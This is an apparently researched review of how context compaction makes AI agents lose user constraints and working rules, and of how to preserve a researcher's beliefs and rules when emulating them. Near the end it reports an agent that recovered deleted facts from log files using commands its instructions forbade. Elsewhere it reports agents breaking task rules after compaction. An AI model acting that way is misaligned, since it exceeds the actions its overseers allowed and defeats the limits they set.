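Salle and colleagues say the scores stayed stable because the goal never changed and the agents' work was on disk, so an agent that had forgotten its progress could read its own files. Agents could not recover the rules for the task this way.

The program-rebuilding task has three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. They appear once, in the first message. The request for a summary explicitly asked for "constraints, or preferences that should persist", but the models often left them out anyway:

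| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three | Compactions per run at the lowest threshold, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% | 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% | 4.9 |

These figures may be slightly too low. When a person checked 110 summaries, most disagreements with the LLM judge were over rules that the judge had counted as present and the person had not.

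Models differ so much that the choice of model matters more than most choices of prompt. Results for one summarizer are therefore weak evidence about others, including models released since then.

Salle and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in ordinary use, using 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and a judge checked whether the next summary preserved them. The summaries preserved 81% overall, but they dropped 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could touch. They dropped only 6.2% of feature requirements, which specify what to build.

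The sample is small. The 35.9% is 14 of 39 instructions, and the 6.2% is 6 of 96 requirements. If every item were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 23–52% and 3–13%, which don't overlap. But constraints from the same session aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. With a second judge from another company, the overall loss was 24.5% instead of 19%, and instructions about how to work still disappeared much more often than feature requirements.

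The overall survival rate of 81% in the coding sessions is much higher than Wang and colleagues' 17%. Much of the difference probably comes from the material. Over a third of the constraints in the coding sessions were feature requirements, which a summarizer needs to describe the job. The users' instructions also concerned the work at hand, whereas Wang and colleagues put theirs at the start of unrelated histories. The models also differed. The coding sessions are probably the better guide for a researcher's rules about their own experiments.

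It is less clear that losing a rule changes what the agent does. On the program-rebuilding task, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of the cases where the latest summary had dropped it and 0.3% of those where the summary had kept it. In the coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule had also done so before the first compaction, so compaction can't have caused those earlier violations.

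### Why the losses don't simply multiply

One might expect repeated compaction to remove rules at a steady rate. In Salle and colleagues' program-rebuilding runs, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction. Each rule therefore had a 1 − 0.92/3, or about 69%, chance of surviving. If every later compaction were equally risky, and independent of the ones before, the number of rules missing after *n* compactions would be

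missing = 3 × (1 − 0.693ⁿ)

This predicts much faster losses than Salle and colleagues observed:

| Compactions | Missing if losses were independent | Missing in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 2.92 | 1.93 |
| 15 | 2.99 | 2.41 |
| 30 | 3.00 | 2.65 |

One reason is that the 69% is an average over models with very different loss rates. Suppose half the runs use a model that loses 60% of its remaining rules at every compaction, and half use one that loses 2%. The average loss at the first compaction is 31%, about the same as in the experiment. After ten compactions, the first model has lost nearly all three rules and the second has lost about 0.55 on average. The overall average is about 1.8, far below the 2.9 that a uniform 31% loss would give, because nearly all the surviving rules are in the second model's runs, where few are lost at each compaction.

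Losses may also be uneven within a single run. A rule that survives the first compaction now sits in a short summary instead of a very long history, often under a heading for instructions, and the model might then copy it from one summary to the next almost automatically. The first compaction would therefore be the most likely to drop rules, and it did remove 0.92 rules on average, nearly as many as the next nine combined (1.01). But differences between models could produce the same pattern, so the averages can't show how much of it comes from copying.

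The mix of runs also changes from one average to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted its context far less often than the other two models, so it contributes much less to the averages after 15 or 30 compactions than to the average after one. The later averages come mostly from the GPT models, which drop more rules. Some of the rise from 1.93 to 2.65 may therefore come from this change in the mix rather than from further losses within runs.

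Some of the growth is probably real, though. After the first compaction, both GPT models were already missing more than one rule on average, and the average across all three models was 0.92. If the models contributed similar numbers of runs, GPT-5.3-Codex was missing at most about 1.8 rules at that point. Its average over all compactions was 2.73, so its later summaries must have been missing more rules than its first.

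*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors on the task itself will grow faster than the number of compactions, because a mistake in one summary also distorts the next. Salle and colleagues' scores don't show this for every model. GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions, while GPT-5.3-Codex declined from about eight. A count of missing rules is a poor test of the prediction because it can't go above three. An emulation with a false belief in its summary might well get worse in the predicted way, because it would plan experiments around the belief and then summarize their results.

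### The shuffled-label rule on a long run

These results apply only by inference to line 4 of the five-line note, "I don't believe a probe until it beats one trained on shuffled labels." The studies tested instructions that users gave to a model, but line 4 is a researcher's remark about their own standards. Nobody seems to have tested whether compaction preserves remarks like that.

It might be less likely than an instruction to stay in the summaries, because it isn't addressed to the model, it has no label such as "important constraint", and a summarizer could treat it as an opinion about one experiment. But if the run is about probes, its direct relevance may help keep it in.

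If a rule survives as often as the instructions about how to work did in the coding sessions, it has a 64% chance of surviving the first compaction. Its chance of surviving ten would be about 1% if each later compaction were just as risky and independent of the others, but would stay at 64% if a rule that survived once were always copied forward. The rules for rebuilding a program fell in between, with about 36% left after ten compactions. This range is too wide to be of much use for planning, so builders need to measure the loss with their own model and prompt, over as many compactions as a real run would have.

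The rule could also disappear without anything looking wrong. An emulation that still has line 4 in its context trains a probe, runs the shuffled-label control and saves the result to a file. The next summary records that the probe passed. The file shows that the control is finished, but neither the file nor the summary contains the rule that made the emulation run it. When the second probe transfers in most runs, the emulation may simply report that it works.

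A profile in the system prompt that included the rule in line 4 would protect it, so the rules most at risk are those the researcher adds during the run. A new rule will probably survive the next compaction because it is recent, but after that it lasts only if each new summary repeats it.

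## Which losses would erase a particular researcher

How much a loss matters depends on what the underlying model does without the missing text. Losing the shuffled-label rule, for example, changes nothing if the model would have run that control anyway. One could measure the effect by removing one kind of content from a researcher's record and comparing the emulation's decisions with the person's. Nobody seems to have done this. The closest experiments simulate ordinary people answering survey questions.

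### Simulating 1,052 people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on social issues. The participants also took a personality test and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and played economic games for real money. The researchers put each interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a model's prompt and asked the model to answer as that person. They first used GPT-4o, and used Claude Opus 5.5 in a later revision of the paper.

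The table shows how often the answers matched the person's own on 150 questions from the survey. The simulations used Claude Opus 5.5.

| Basis for the answers | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The commonest answer to each question | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Interview with 80% removed at random | 67.1% |
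| Full interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People's answers change somewhat over two weeks, so 79.5% is a realistic ceiling. Predictions from the interview closed half the gap between guessing the most common answer and that ceiling, and predictions from the interview and surveys together closed two-thirds. The self-written paragraph barely helped, which suggests that very short profiles may predict poorly even when they are in the person's own words.

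Removing four-fifths of the interview lowered the score by only 2.3 points. One reason is that the model rarely needed a direct answer. The interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can guess that they have no supervisor at work. Much of what a person says is redundant because it can be inferred from other things they say.

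### When a summary replaces the record

Park and colleagues also had GPT-4o turn each transcript into a list of short entries, for example that the person was an only child. Each list kept the facts but removed most of the person's wording. In the early GPT-4o version, with 100 people, accuracy was 63.98% from transcripts and 63.35% from summaries, a difference that could be due to chance. With Claude Opus 5.5 and all 1,052 people, it was 69.4% from transcripts and 68.7% from summaries. That loss is almost certainly real, but the summaries kept 91% of the interviews' advantage over demographics.

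Summaries did worse in two other studies of *digital twins*, which are simulations of specific people. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and decisions. They then had models predict the answers to 88 of these questions from the rest. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a German household survey, with up to 766 answers per person. In both studies, a near miss on a scale earned partial credit, so their percentages are not comparable with those from Park and colleagues.

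| Study | Model | Full record | Summary | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.4% | 68.7% | 0.8 |
| Toubia and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 71.7% | 68.0% | 3.7 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Qwen 3 | 76.2% | 75.9% | 0.3 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Gemma 4 | 77.3% | 72.5% | 4.8 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Ministral 3 | 75.5% | 65.7% | 9.8 |

(The first loss is 0.8 rather than 0.7 because of rounding.)

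Random guessing scored 59.2% in the study by Toubia and colleagues, so the 3.7 points lost with the summary were about 30% of the full record's advantage over guessing.

The form of the summary probably explains part of the difference between studies. Park and colleagues' summaries were lists of separate answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann, whose summaries were dense prose, give an example of what this did to one answer. A woman had chosen "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about being annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary said only that she does not react annoyed. A twin given that sentence could work out the direction of her answer but not the degree. This also fits Kinzinger and Hartmann's finding that the summaries hardly affected how well the twins ranked people against each other on a question, although the twins' individual answers were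 further from the real ones.

Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though. When Toubia and colleagues gave the model the summary *and* the full answers, it scored 67.9%, compared with 70.5% for the same answers alone. The summary seems to have made the model rely less on the better evidence in the full answers. An emulation given a vague profile along with its notes might likewise do worse than one given the notes alone.

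### Closer to the model than to the person

An emulation that loses content falls back on the model default, so it matters how much the default shapes its answers even when nothing is missing. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. They compared the people's answers with those of three simulations based on GPT-4.1. One had all of a person's earlier answers, another had only demographics, and the third had no information about the person and so showed the model default.

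| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers were 0.175 away from the default on average and 0.252 away from the person's. In other words, the twins were closer to the model than to the people they represented. With no personal information, the distance to the person was 0.266. So the 500 answers moved the twin quite a lot but brought it only 0.014 closer to its target. (Some of the movement was random, since the model doesn't always give the same answer twice.)

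Peng and colleagues also tried a summary a tenth as long as the full record and found that it worked about as well. This is weak evidence for summaries, because the full record had added so little that a summary could hardly lose anything.

Other studies found a weaker pull towards the default. Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins gained up to 10.8 points from personal information, compared with 1.4 in the study by Peng and colleagues. Park and colleagues compared their simulations with a generic one that had no information about the person. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the generic simulation on 75% of questions and with the person on 61%. Simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%).

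The questions probably explain more of the difference than the models do, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro without much improvement. Park and colleagues predicted answers about attitudes and circumstances similar to those the person had already discussed, while many of the new studies asked people to react to something unfamiliar. A new research problem is more like something unfamiliar, so an emulated researcher could also be pulled strongly towards the default.

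The default is especially hard to shift when the model treats one answer as correct. Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of the people refused it, but only 4% of their digital twins did. In another task, the twins always chose the strategy with the best odds, while only about 30% of the people did. An emulated researcher may likewise accept a standard method that the real researcher distrusts for an unpopular reason.

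### How an average hides the loss that matters

In Park and colleagues' result, using a summary lowered the score by 0.8 points, or about one answer per person on 150 questions. That doesn't mean an emulation built from a good summary loses only about 1% of the person, because the score doesn't distinguish a trivial detail from the belief the person would least like to lose. If a summary dropped someone's most distinctive conviction and kept everything else, the score would fall by two-thirds of a point.

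Capturing what is unusual about a person also adds little to the score on these tests. Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 59.3% without any information about individuals. Random guessing scores 35%, which corresponds to about three options per question, so even a less common answer is usually one that many other people gave. The survey has no option for a view that only a handful of people hold, yet such views may be the reason for emulating one researcher instead of another.

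In Kinzinger and Hartmann's results, personal information helped most on the questions the model answered worst without it. Going from basic demographics to the full record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the hardest third of the questions and by 2.2 on the easiest third. Some of this difference is inevitable, since the model already scored 88% on the easy questions and had little room to improve. Still, if the model can answer most of a test's questions without personal information, the average will understate how much a missing conviction reduces accuracy.

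Most importantly, none of these studies included a research problem as a task. Predicting whether someone trusts the courts is different from judging, as that person would, whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug.

### Sounding like the person

Other experiments test whether people who know someone can tell them from a simulation. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages. It compared fine-tuning a small model on the messages with two methods that leave the model unchanged and look up relevant messages for each question. It also tested fine-tuning and lookup together. Seven of the volunteer's friends then ranked the real reply and the simulated ones by how likely each was to be the volunteer's.

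The friends picked the real reply most often, followed by replies from the combined methods, fine-tuning alone, and looking up messages alone. Fine-tuning was better at chat style, and looking up messages was better at opinions. Asked about films, the fine-tuned model named mysteries and science fiction in a short, natural reply. The model with access to old messages named action and fantasy, and mentioned *The Lord of the Rings*. Both replies sound human, but they describe people with different tastes.

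Five strangers who had only a basic profile of the volunteer ranked some of the simulated replies above the real ones. The study had one volunteer and used a model of 7 billion parameters, so it can't establish much about simulations in general. But it suggests that a reader who doesn't know the researcher is a poor judge of whether an emulation resembles them.

The best-known early attempt to imitate a thinker dates from 2023, when Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, collected four answers to each from the model, and had 425 people try to pick out his. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his answer 51% of the time, where guessing would give 20%, and people with no background in philosophy scored close to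 chance. The experts did less well than expected, according to a later review, *From Text to Discovery* (2026). The imitation was impressive for a model that old. But an answer can be plausible enough to fool an expert without being what Dennett thought, and these questions were in a field where he had published for decades.

Recognition tests can also mislead a builder about which losses matter most. When Wellyanto and colleagues asked people how they told a friend from an impostor in a text chat, participants cited writing style, personality and biographical facts. In *IMPersona* (2025), the judge has a three-minute conversation. A working rule about probes is unlikely to come up in that time, whereas a missing "haha" could decide the result. A builder who used such a test to choose what to keep would preserve the researcher's voice but might never notice that their judgment was missing.

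### Three questions about each loss

Since no experiment compares the losses directly, any ranking has to be an argument. This one rests on three questions about each item in the record:

- **Does it differ from the model default?** If not, the model will supply it anyway.
- **Can the emulation recover it elsewhere?** A missing parameter count may be in a results file.
- **Does it change decisions?** Some true and distinctive facts about a person never affect their work.

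A loss is costly only if the answers are yes, no and yes. For a single item, one can combine them into a rough count:

changed decisions = decisions the item bears on × chance that the default differs × chance that nothing else restores it

Suppose an emulation trains 20 probes during a run. The figures below are invented.

| Lost item | Decisions it bears on | Default differs | Nothing restores it | Changed decisions |
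|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule about shuffled labels | 20 | 40% | 75% | 6 |
| Which model the first probe was trained on | 20 | 100% | 5% | 1 |
| "Hmm, no, go back" | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The default could never guess which model the researcher had used, but the emulation can nearly always look it up. The default might well run the shuffled-label control without being told to, yet losing that rule still does six times as much damage as losing the model's name. The count treats all decisions as equal, but announcing a false result is worse than wasting an afternoon, so a fuller version would weight each decision by how much harm a mistake would do.

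Applied to the kinds of content that summaries lose, the three questions suggest this order:

| Rank | Lost content | Differs from the default? | Recoverable elsewhere? | Changes decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dissent with its reasons | nearly always, if it goes against the field | rarely | yes, about which results to build on |
| 2 | Working rules | sometimes | partly, from code and old results | yes, in each new experiment |
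| 3 | Degrees of belief | often | partly, by weighing the evidence again | near a threshold |
| 4 | Limits on scope | often | usually, from papers and data | outside the tested range |
| 5 | Style | nearly always | easily, from anything the person wrote | rarely |

**Dissent with its reasons** comes first because the rest of the record may not restore it and may even contradict it. If a summary drops line 3 of the five-line note, the emulation still has a results file showing that the probe transferred, and perhaps messages in which colleagues call the matter settled. Inferring the researcher's view from these would give the wrong answer, and the model's default will usually be the same wrong answer.

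Simulations also tend to make people more typical of their own side than they are. Park and colleagues measured how closely political and social attitudes followed ideology. The average correlation was 0.26 among the participants, 0.43 in simulations based on interviews and 0.57 in those based on demographics. By analogy, an emulation whose profile calls someone "a sceptic about interpretability" may express the usual sceptical opinions, including those the researcher rejects. The reasons for a dissenting view belong in the profile with it, because they determine when the researcher would drop it. A dissenting view that the model would express by default is less important to record.

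**Working rules** are next. Any strong model already follows many of them, such as checking code for bugs before trusting a surprising number. The rules at risk are stricter, more laborious or odder than normal practice. An old script may show that the researcher once ran a control, but not that they refuse to believe a result without it.

The economic games suggest that such rules are hard to infer from a person's opinions. Participants made choices such as how much money to share or whether to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.28 when they were given a two-hour interview about the person's life and 0.27 when they were given only demographics. Predicting the average choice for everyone also gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The interview therefore didn't help predict how people would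 act when money was at stake. The games are very different from research, but an emulation that has lost a rule probably can't reconstruct it from the researcher's general outlook.

The order of the top two could easily be reversed, because some researchers hold fairly ordinary opinions and are distinctive mainly for how strictly they test them. Any rule against an irreversible action, such as publishing a result or deleting data, should rank above everything else, because one violation may do serious harm.

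**Degrees of belief** matter when a decision depends on them. Suppose a control takes one day, and building on a false result would waste ten. If the researcher believes the result with probability *p*, and the control would reliably expose a false one, the control is worth running when

(1 − *p*) × 10 > 1, which means *p* < 0.9

At 60% confidence, the researcher would lose four days on average by skipping the control, so they run it. If a summary changes "maybe 60%" to "probably" and the emulation reads that as 80%, the expected loss is two days and it still runs the control. If the summary states the result as a fact and the emulation takes it to be 95% certain, the expected loss is half a day and it skips the control. Only removing the hedge changes the decision here, and when summarizers changed the strength of clinical findings, they nearly always made them definite.

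Beliefs rank below rules because an emulation that still has the evidence can form its own estimate, and a good model may end up close to 60%. Some beliefs, such as a feeling that a certain kind of result "never holds up", rest on experience the record doesn't contain. The emulation's estimates will be much worse for these beliefs, which are closer to dissents and should rank with them.

**Limits on scope** are just as easy to lose, but someone has usually written them down in a more durable form. If the models had under 10 billion parameters, for example, that limit will be in both the paper and the experiment's configuration file. But the emulation may not check these sources, because "probes transfer" doesn't seem to be missing anything. The loss also has no effect until the work moves outside the tested range. A limit that exists only in conversation, such as "I'd trust this for factual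 questions and nothing else", has no written backup and is really a working rule.

**Style** comes last. It differs from the default more visibly than anything else on the list, but it can be recovered from any old email, and few research decisions depend on it. The closest to a direct test is Park and colleagues' study, whose summaries removed most of the participants' wording and some content. Together, these losses lowered the survey score by 0.8 points, and their effect on predicting personality was too small to distinguish from zero.

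The ranking omits position in the text because position isn't a kind of content. Position affects how likely a summary is to lose an item, while the ranking covers how much damage the loss would do. The risk is the product of the two. In the invented example where a summary kept 70% of items from the opening and 35% from the middle, the expected loss from the shuffled-label rule would be 0.30 × 6 = 1.8 decisions if it came first and 0.65 × 6 = 3.9 if it came in the middle. The expected loss from the "hmm" would be zero in either place. For the same reason, a scope limit that a summarizer nearly always drops could be a bigger risk than a dissent it nearly always keeps. Losing working rules does a lot of damage, and compaction also tends to lose them more often than facts about the task.

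### The case against the ranking

The ranking treats a person as a list of items, but much of what makes a researcher good may not fit on a list, because experts often can't state the rules they follow. A transcript of someone puzzling over a strange result shows what they noticed first, what they didn't bother to check and when they gave up. A model can continue the transcript in the same way even if no one has named those habits. If most of an emulation's resemblance to the researcher comes from these unnamed habits, the original wording and order matter most, and a summary could keep every dissent and rule and still fail to reproduce how the researcher works. The study of student forum posts gives this some support, because bullet points preserved the subject of a post but lost much of the evidence that the student was confused.

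The small loss in Park and colleagues' summary test doesn't refute this objection, because a model can guess whether a participant owns a gun without reasoning like them. The objection is therefore a good reason to rank surface style separately from examples of the researcher's reasoning. Surface style can stay at the bottom of the ranking. The examples may belong near the top, though no experiment so far shows how high.

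The ranking may also underestimate how predictable people are, at least for views that follow from a common principle. Someone who rejects three results because of contaminated controls will probably reject a fourth with the same flaw. The survey simulations lost little accuracy when four-fifths of an interview was removed, so an emulation with twenty of a researcher's dissents might well infer the twenty-first. A researcher's most original views would be harder to infer, because the simulations filled in missing answers largely from what tends to go together in people generally, and those views don't go together with anything in the model's training.

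The ranking also assumes that the researcher is represented only by text in the prompt. If training can put a researcher's convictions into the weights, a careless profile would do much less harm. The highest survey score in Park and colleagues' study, 75.2%, came from a fine-tuned model, but that model was trained on *other* participants' answers to the same questions. It still needed each person's interview and surveys in the prompt, and a version trained and prompted with demographics alone reached only 62.2%. This shows that training can help a model use a person's record, but not that it can store that person's convictions in the weights.

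*InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) tested simulations of public figures, who may have appeared in a model's original training data. Given only a person's name, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 85.9% of multiple-choice questions about facts from 100 people's interviews. Adding 1,000 of the person's earlier answers raised this to 89.3%. Some of the questions were probably easy to guess, but a model may well already contain a good deal of information about a famous researcher. The earlier answers helped more with open-ended questions, where the share of responses that contradicted known facts about the person fell from 19.9% to 12.4%, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned an open model on interviews, it picked up the person's way of talking but got more facts wrong than models that had the interviews in the prompt.

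So far, fine-tuning has captured a researcher's manner better than their convictions. But Guo and colleagues used a small model and adjusted it only lightly, because retraining all its weights on the messages had made it much worse. Larger models and better training methods might store what a researcher believes as reliably as how they write. The highest-ranked losses would then matter less for anything in the training data, but a doubt the researcher raised after training would still exist only in the text.

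## Writing a summary that keeps the person, and testing it

Nobody seems to have tested a complete method for summarizing a researcher's record, but the evidence on its parts supports working in this order:

1. Choose the items that must survive, if possible with the researcher.
2. Store them outside the running summary, where compaction can't rewrite them.
3. Have a model summarize the rest.
4. Check the result against the record, item by item.
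5. Repair what is missing or altered, and check again.

The ranking of losses suggests that a summary should first include dissents with their reasons, working rules, and any degree of belief that a decision depends on. It should also include a few unedited passages of the researcher working through a problem, because the habits that matter most may be ones nobody can list. Space is rarely an obstacle, since a hundred entries of 200 tokens each would take up 20,000 tokens, or 2% of a million-token window.

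### An entry for each belief

Here is an entry for the main belief in the five-line note:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probe reads a real feature. |
| Strength | "maybe 60%" |
| Scope | One probe, which transferred in 14 of 20 runs, on models under 10 billion parameters |
| Reason | For doubting it: the control shared training data. For believing it: not stated. |
| Who disagrees | The rest of the group, who call the matter settled |
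| Exact quotation | "I think, maybe 60%, that the probe reads a real feature." "The rest of the group calls this settled; I don't, because the control shared training data." |
| Source | Probe note, lines 1–3, with its date |

The note doesn't give "because it transferred" as the reason for the belief, so the entry shouldn't either, though someone could ask the researcher. Line 4, the rule about shuffled labels, needs its own entry because it applies to every probe. Line 5 is best kept whole, as an example of how the researcher reasons.

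The summary should use the researcher's own words for how strongly they hold a belief. In *Belief Memory* (2026), a model gives each stored conclusion a confidence score, which the paper warns is not a calibrated probability. The system then combines scores with a formula called noisy-OR, which treats each new piece of support as independent. In its usual form, the formula would turn two mentions of "maybe 60%" into 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%, even though the researcher had only repeated themselves.

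The quotation and source matter because the other fields are a summary. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) compared two ways of storing long conversations. One kept the transcript in 512-character chunks, and the other had GPT-4o-mini extract decisions, to-dos, key facts and similar items, each with a supporting quotation. The unedited chunks worked better, so even entries with quotations are no replacement for the original text. *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (2026) uses its short entries only as an index, and a search returns the original conversation. The source field makes it possible to return to the original here too.

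### Collecting rules during the run

A builder can write entries for the existing record before the run starts, but the researcher may add rules later. Wang and colleagues, who found that compaction dropped most side constraints, also built an extractor that collects constraints as users state them. It uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, without any extra training, and works as follows:

1. After each user message, the small model receives that message, the assistant's previous reply and the list of constraints so far. The reply is there only to explain references such as "do that going forward".
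2. The model decides whether the message contains an instruction that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. It ignores one-off corrections and instructions for the current task, and leaves out anything uncertain.
3. For each constraint it finds, it writes one sentence and copies the words that support it.
4. The software adds new constraints to the list and skips duplicates.
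5. At compaction, the main model summarizes the conversation as usual, and the software attaches the list after the summary.

The next table compares summaries alone with summaries plus the list. Compliance is how often a model picked the obedient response out of two, so guessing would score 50%.

| Setting | Constraints in the summary | Constraints in the list | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance, with the list | Compliance, with the original constraint added |
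|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| Web research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% | 94.4% |

The list kept 91% of process constraints, the type that summaries tended to lose most. It also did much better than a compaction prompt written to preserve constraints, which kept at most 37.6% of them in chat.

The extractor adds little time because it reads only the user's messages and, for reference, the replies just before them. For a history of 100,000 tokens, it took 0.03 seconds with a single user message and at most 12.93 seconds in chat, with about 257 user messages. However, the builder has to run a second model alongside the main one.

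Retention measures how many real constraints the extractor caught, but not how many entries shouldn't be on the list. The procedure also has no step for deleting a rule that the user withdraws. The bigger problem for an emulated researcher is that the extractor looks for instructions to the assistant, so it could miss a remark like line 4. If the remark is in a notebook that the agent opens as a file, the extractor never reads it. A version for emulation should also go through the notes and interviews, and check whether the person would apply any standard it finds there to the next project. Uncertain cases could go to the researcher instead of being left out.

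### Facts the model can look up

Exact details such as parameter counts need a different kind of store. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, propose *knowledge objects*, which are database entries that each hold a subject, a predicate (the property being recorded), a value and the fact's source. The subject and predicate together determine the entry's address. To answer a question, a small model identifies its subject and predicate, the software fetches the entry at that address, and a larger model writes the answer.

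In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarized 2,000 invented facts about drugs in about 3,000 characters. Using the summary, it answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and replied to the other 12 that it didn't have the information. With knowledge objects, it answered all 20 correctly.

Another test hid 20 unusual decisions in a simulated project conversation, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of the usual 3. The model still had 91% of them after one round of compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three, compared with 100% in the store. This time the model used the usual settings without reporting that anything was missing. An emulation would revert to the model's defaults in the same way.

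The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the store, unlike the summary, didn't have to compress anything. The facts were also simple and unambiguous, unlike most of a researcher's opinions. When Zahn and Chana worded questions unusually, for example asking for the "Ki value of Erlotinib against EGFR" when the entry said "Ki for EGFR inhibition", 20% of lookups failed.

Looking up the answer to a question cost about $0.002 however many facts were in the store, compared with $0.57 for putting 7,000 facts in the prompt. Adding 1,000 facts cost $0.36.

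A four-part entry can still lose the reason for a decision. In one of Zahn and Chana's examples, a client has vetoed Redis, a database tool, after an incident. Their sample entry records the team's veto and the meeting date but not the incident. An emulation with only that entry couldn't tell whether the veto still made sense once someone had fixed the cause of the incident. Knowledge objects therefore suit run counts and model names, but dissents need the longer entry, which has a field for the reason.

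### Why a full record on disk isn't enough

The simplest way to lose nothing is to save the whole history to a file. Salle and colleagues tested this with a scaffold that saved the complete history before each compaction and included the file's location in the summary. No model's scores clearly improved. On the task of reproducing papers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same as with ordinary compaction, while GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. That task used only three papers, with two runs of each, so the drop may be partly chance. The scores also hardly depend on the rules that summaries leave out, so the test can't show whether the file would help an agent follow them.

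Still, there are good reasons to doubt that it would. To benefit from a file, an agent has to notice that it is missing something, search for it in the right words, and act on what it finds.

In *Delivery, Not Storage*, Saha (2026) tested the first step on a programming task. In a single run, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 had a memory store with four relevant notes, tools for reading them and instructions that recommended using the tools, but it never opened the store in 114 turns. In two other runs, the scaffold automatically put notes from the same store into the context, and both agents then began using the memory tools themselves.

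The second step is hard when a question gives no hint of what to look for. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) built 125 tasks in which a fact about the user should change the answer to a seemingly unrelated question. For example, a nut allergy matters to someone asking for a macaron recipe, because macarons contain almond flour. Six memory systems could recall up to 100% of the facts when asked directly, but none used them in more than 14.4% of the indirect questions. When the fact was already in the context, the same model applied it 84% of the time, so it had the necessary knowledge. Keeping a simple profile in the context at all times raised the score to 68.8%.

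A researcher's rules are often relevant in this indirect way. A request to draft an abstract about the second probe doesn't mention controls, so the emulation has no obvious reason to search the record for "shuffled labels". If the rule is already in its context, the emulation only has to notice that the rule applies.

Agents do search when they know what is missing. In another experiment, Saha gave ten facts to an agent running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, deleted the file they came from, and compacted the context 108 times. Only two of the summaries contained any of the facts. When the last instruction asked for all ten, the agent recovered them from the scaffold's log files, using commands its instructions forbade. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) also reports that agents searching raw chat logs can rival systems with structured memory. So the full record is worth keeping,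 for answering direct questions and for checking entries against their sources.

Rules are safer when the scaffold supplies their text. In a parallel run with 138 compactions, Saha's scaffold reinserted the ten facts after every compaction, using about 240 tokens each time. All ten reached the agent each time, even though the final summary contained none of them. But this protected only what was in the store. The agent lost track of which files it had already checked and began describing a "Phase 52", although the job had only sixteen phases.

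Saha's scaffold can also tie a note to a file and insert it when the agent first opens that file. This worked in both programming runs, with no false alarms. A builder could tie the rule about shuffled labels to the script that trains probes, so the emulation sees the rule just before it needs it.

### Where to put the profile

This suggests a place for each kind of material:

| Material | Place |
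|---|---|
| Working rules, dissents and main beliefs | System prompt |
| Rules added during the run | A separate list, attached after each summary |
| Parameters, run counts and other exact details | Lookup store |
| Papers, notes and transcripts | Searchable files |
| Progress on the current task | Running summary |

A profile in the system prompt is safe from compaction only if the scaffold sends it with every call. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, began to talk about Paul as someone else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traced the problem to the scaffold, which sent Paul's profile when a session started but not when it resumed. The conversation history was intact, but the system prompt had shrunk from 44,654 characters to 27,478.

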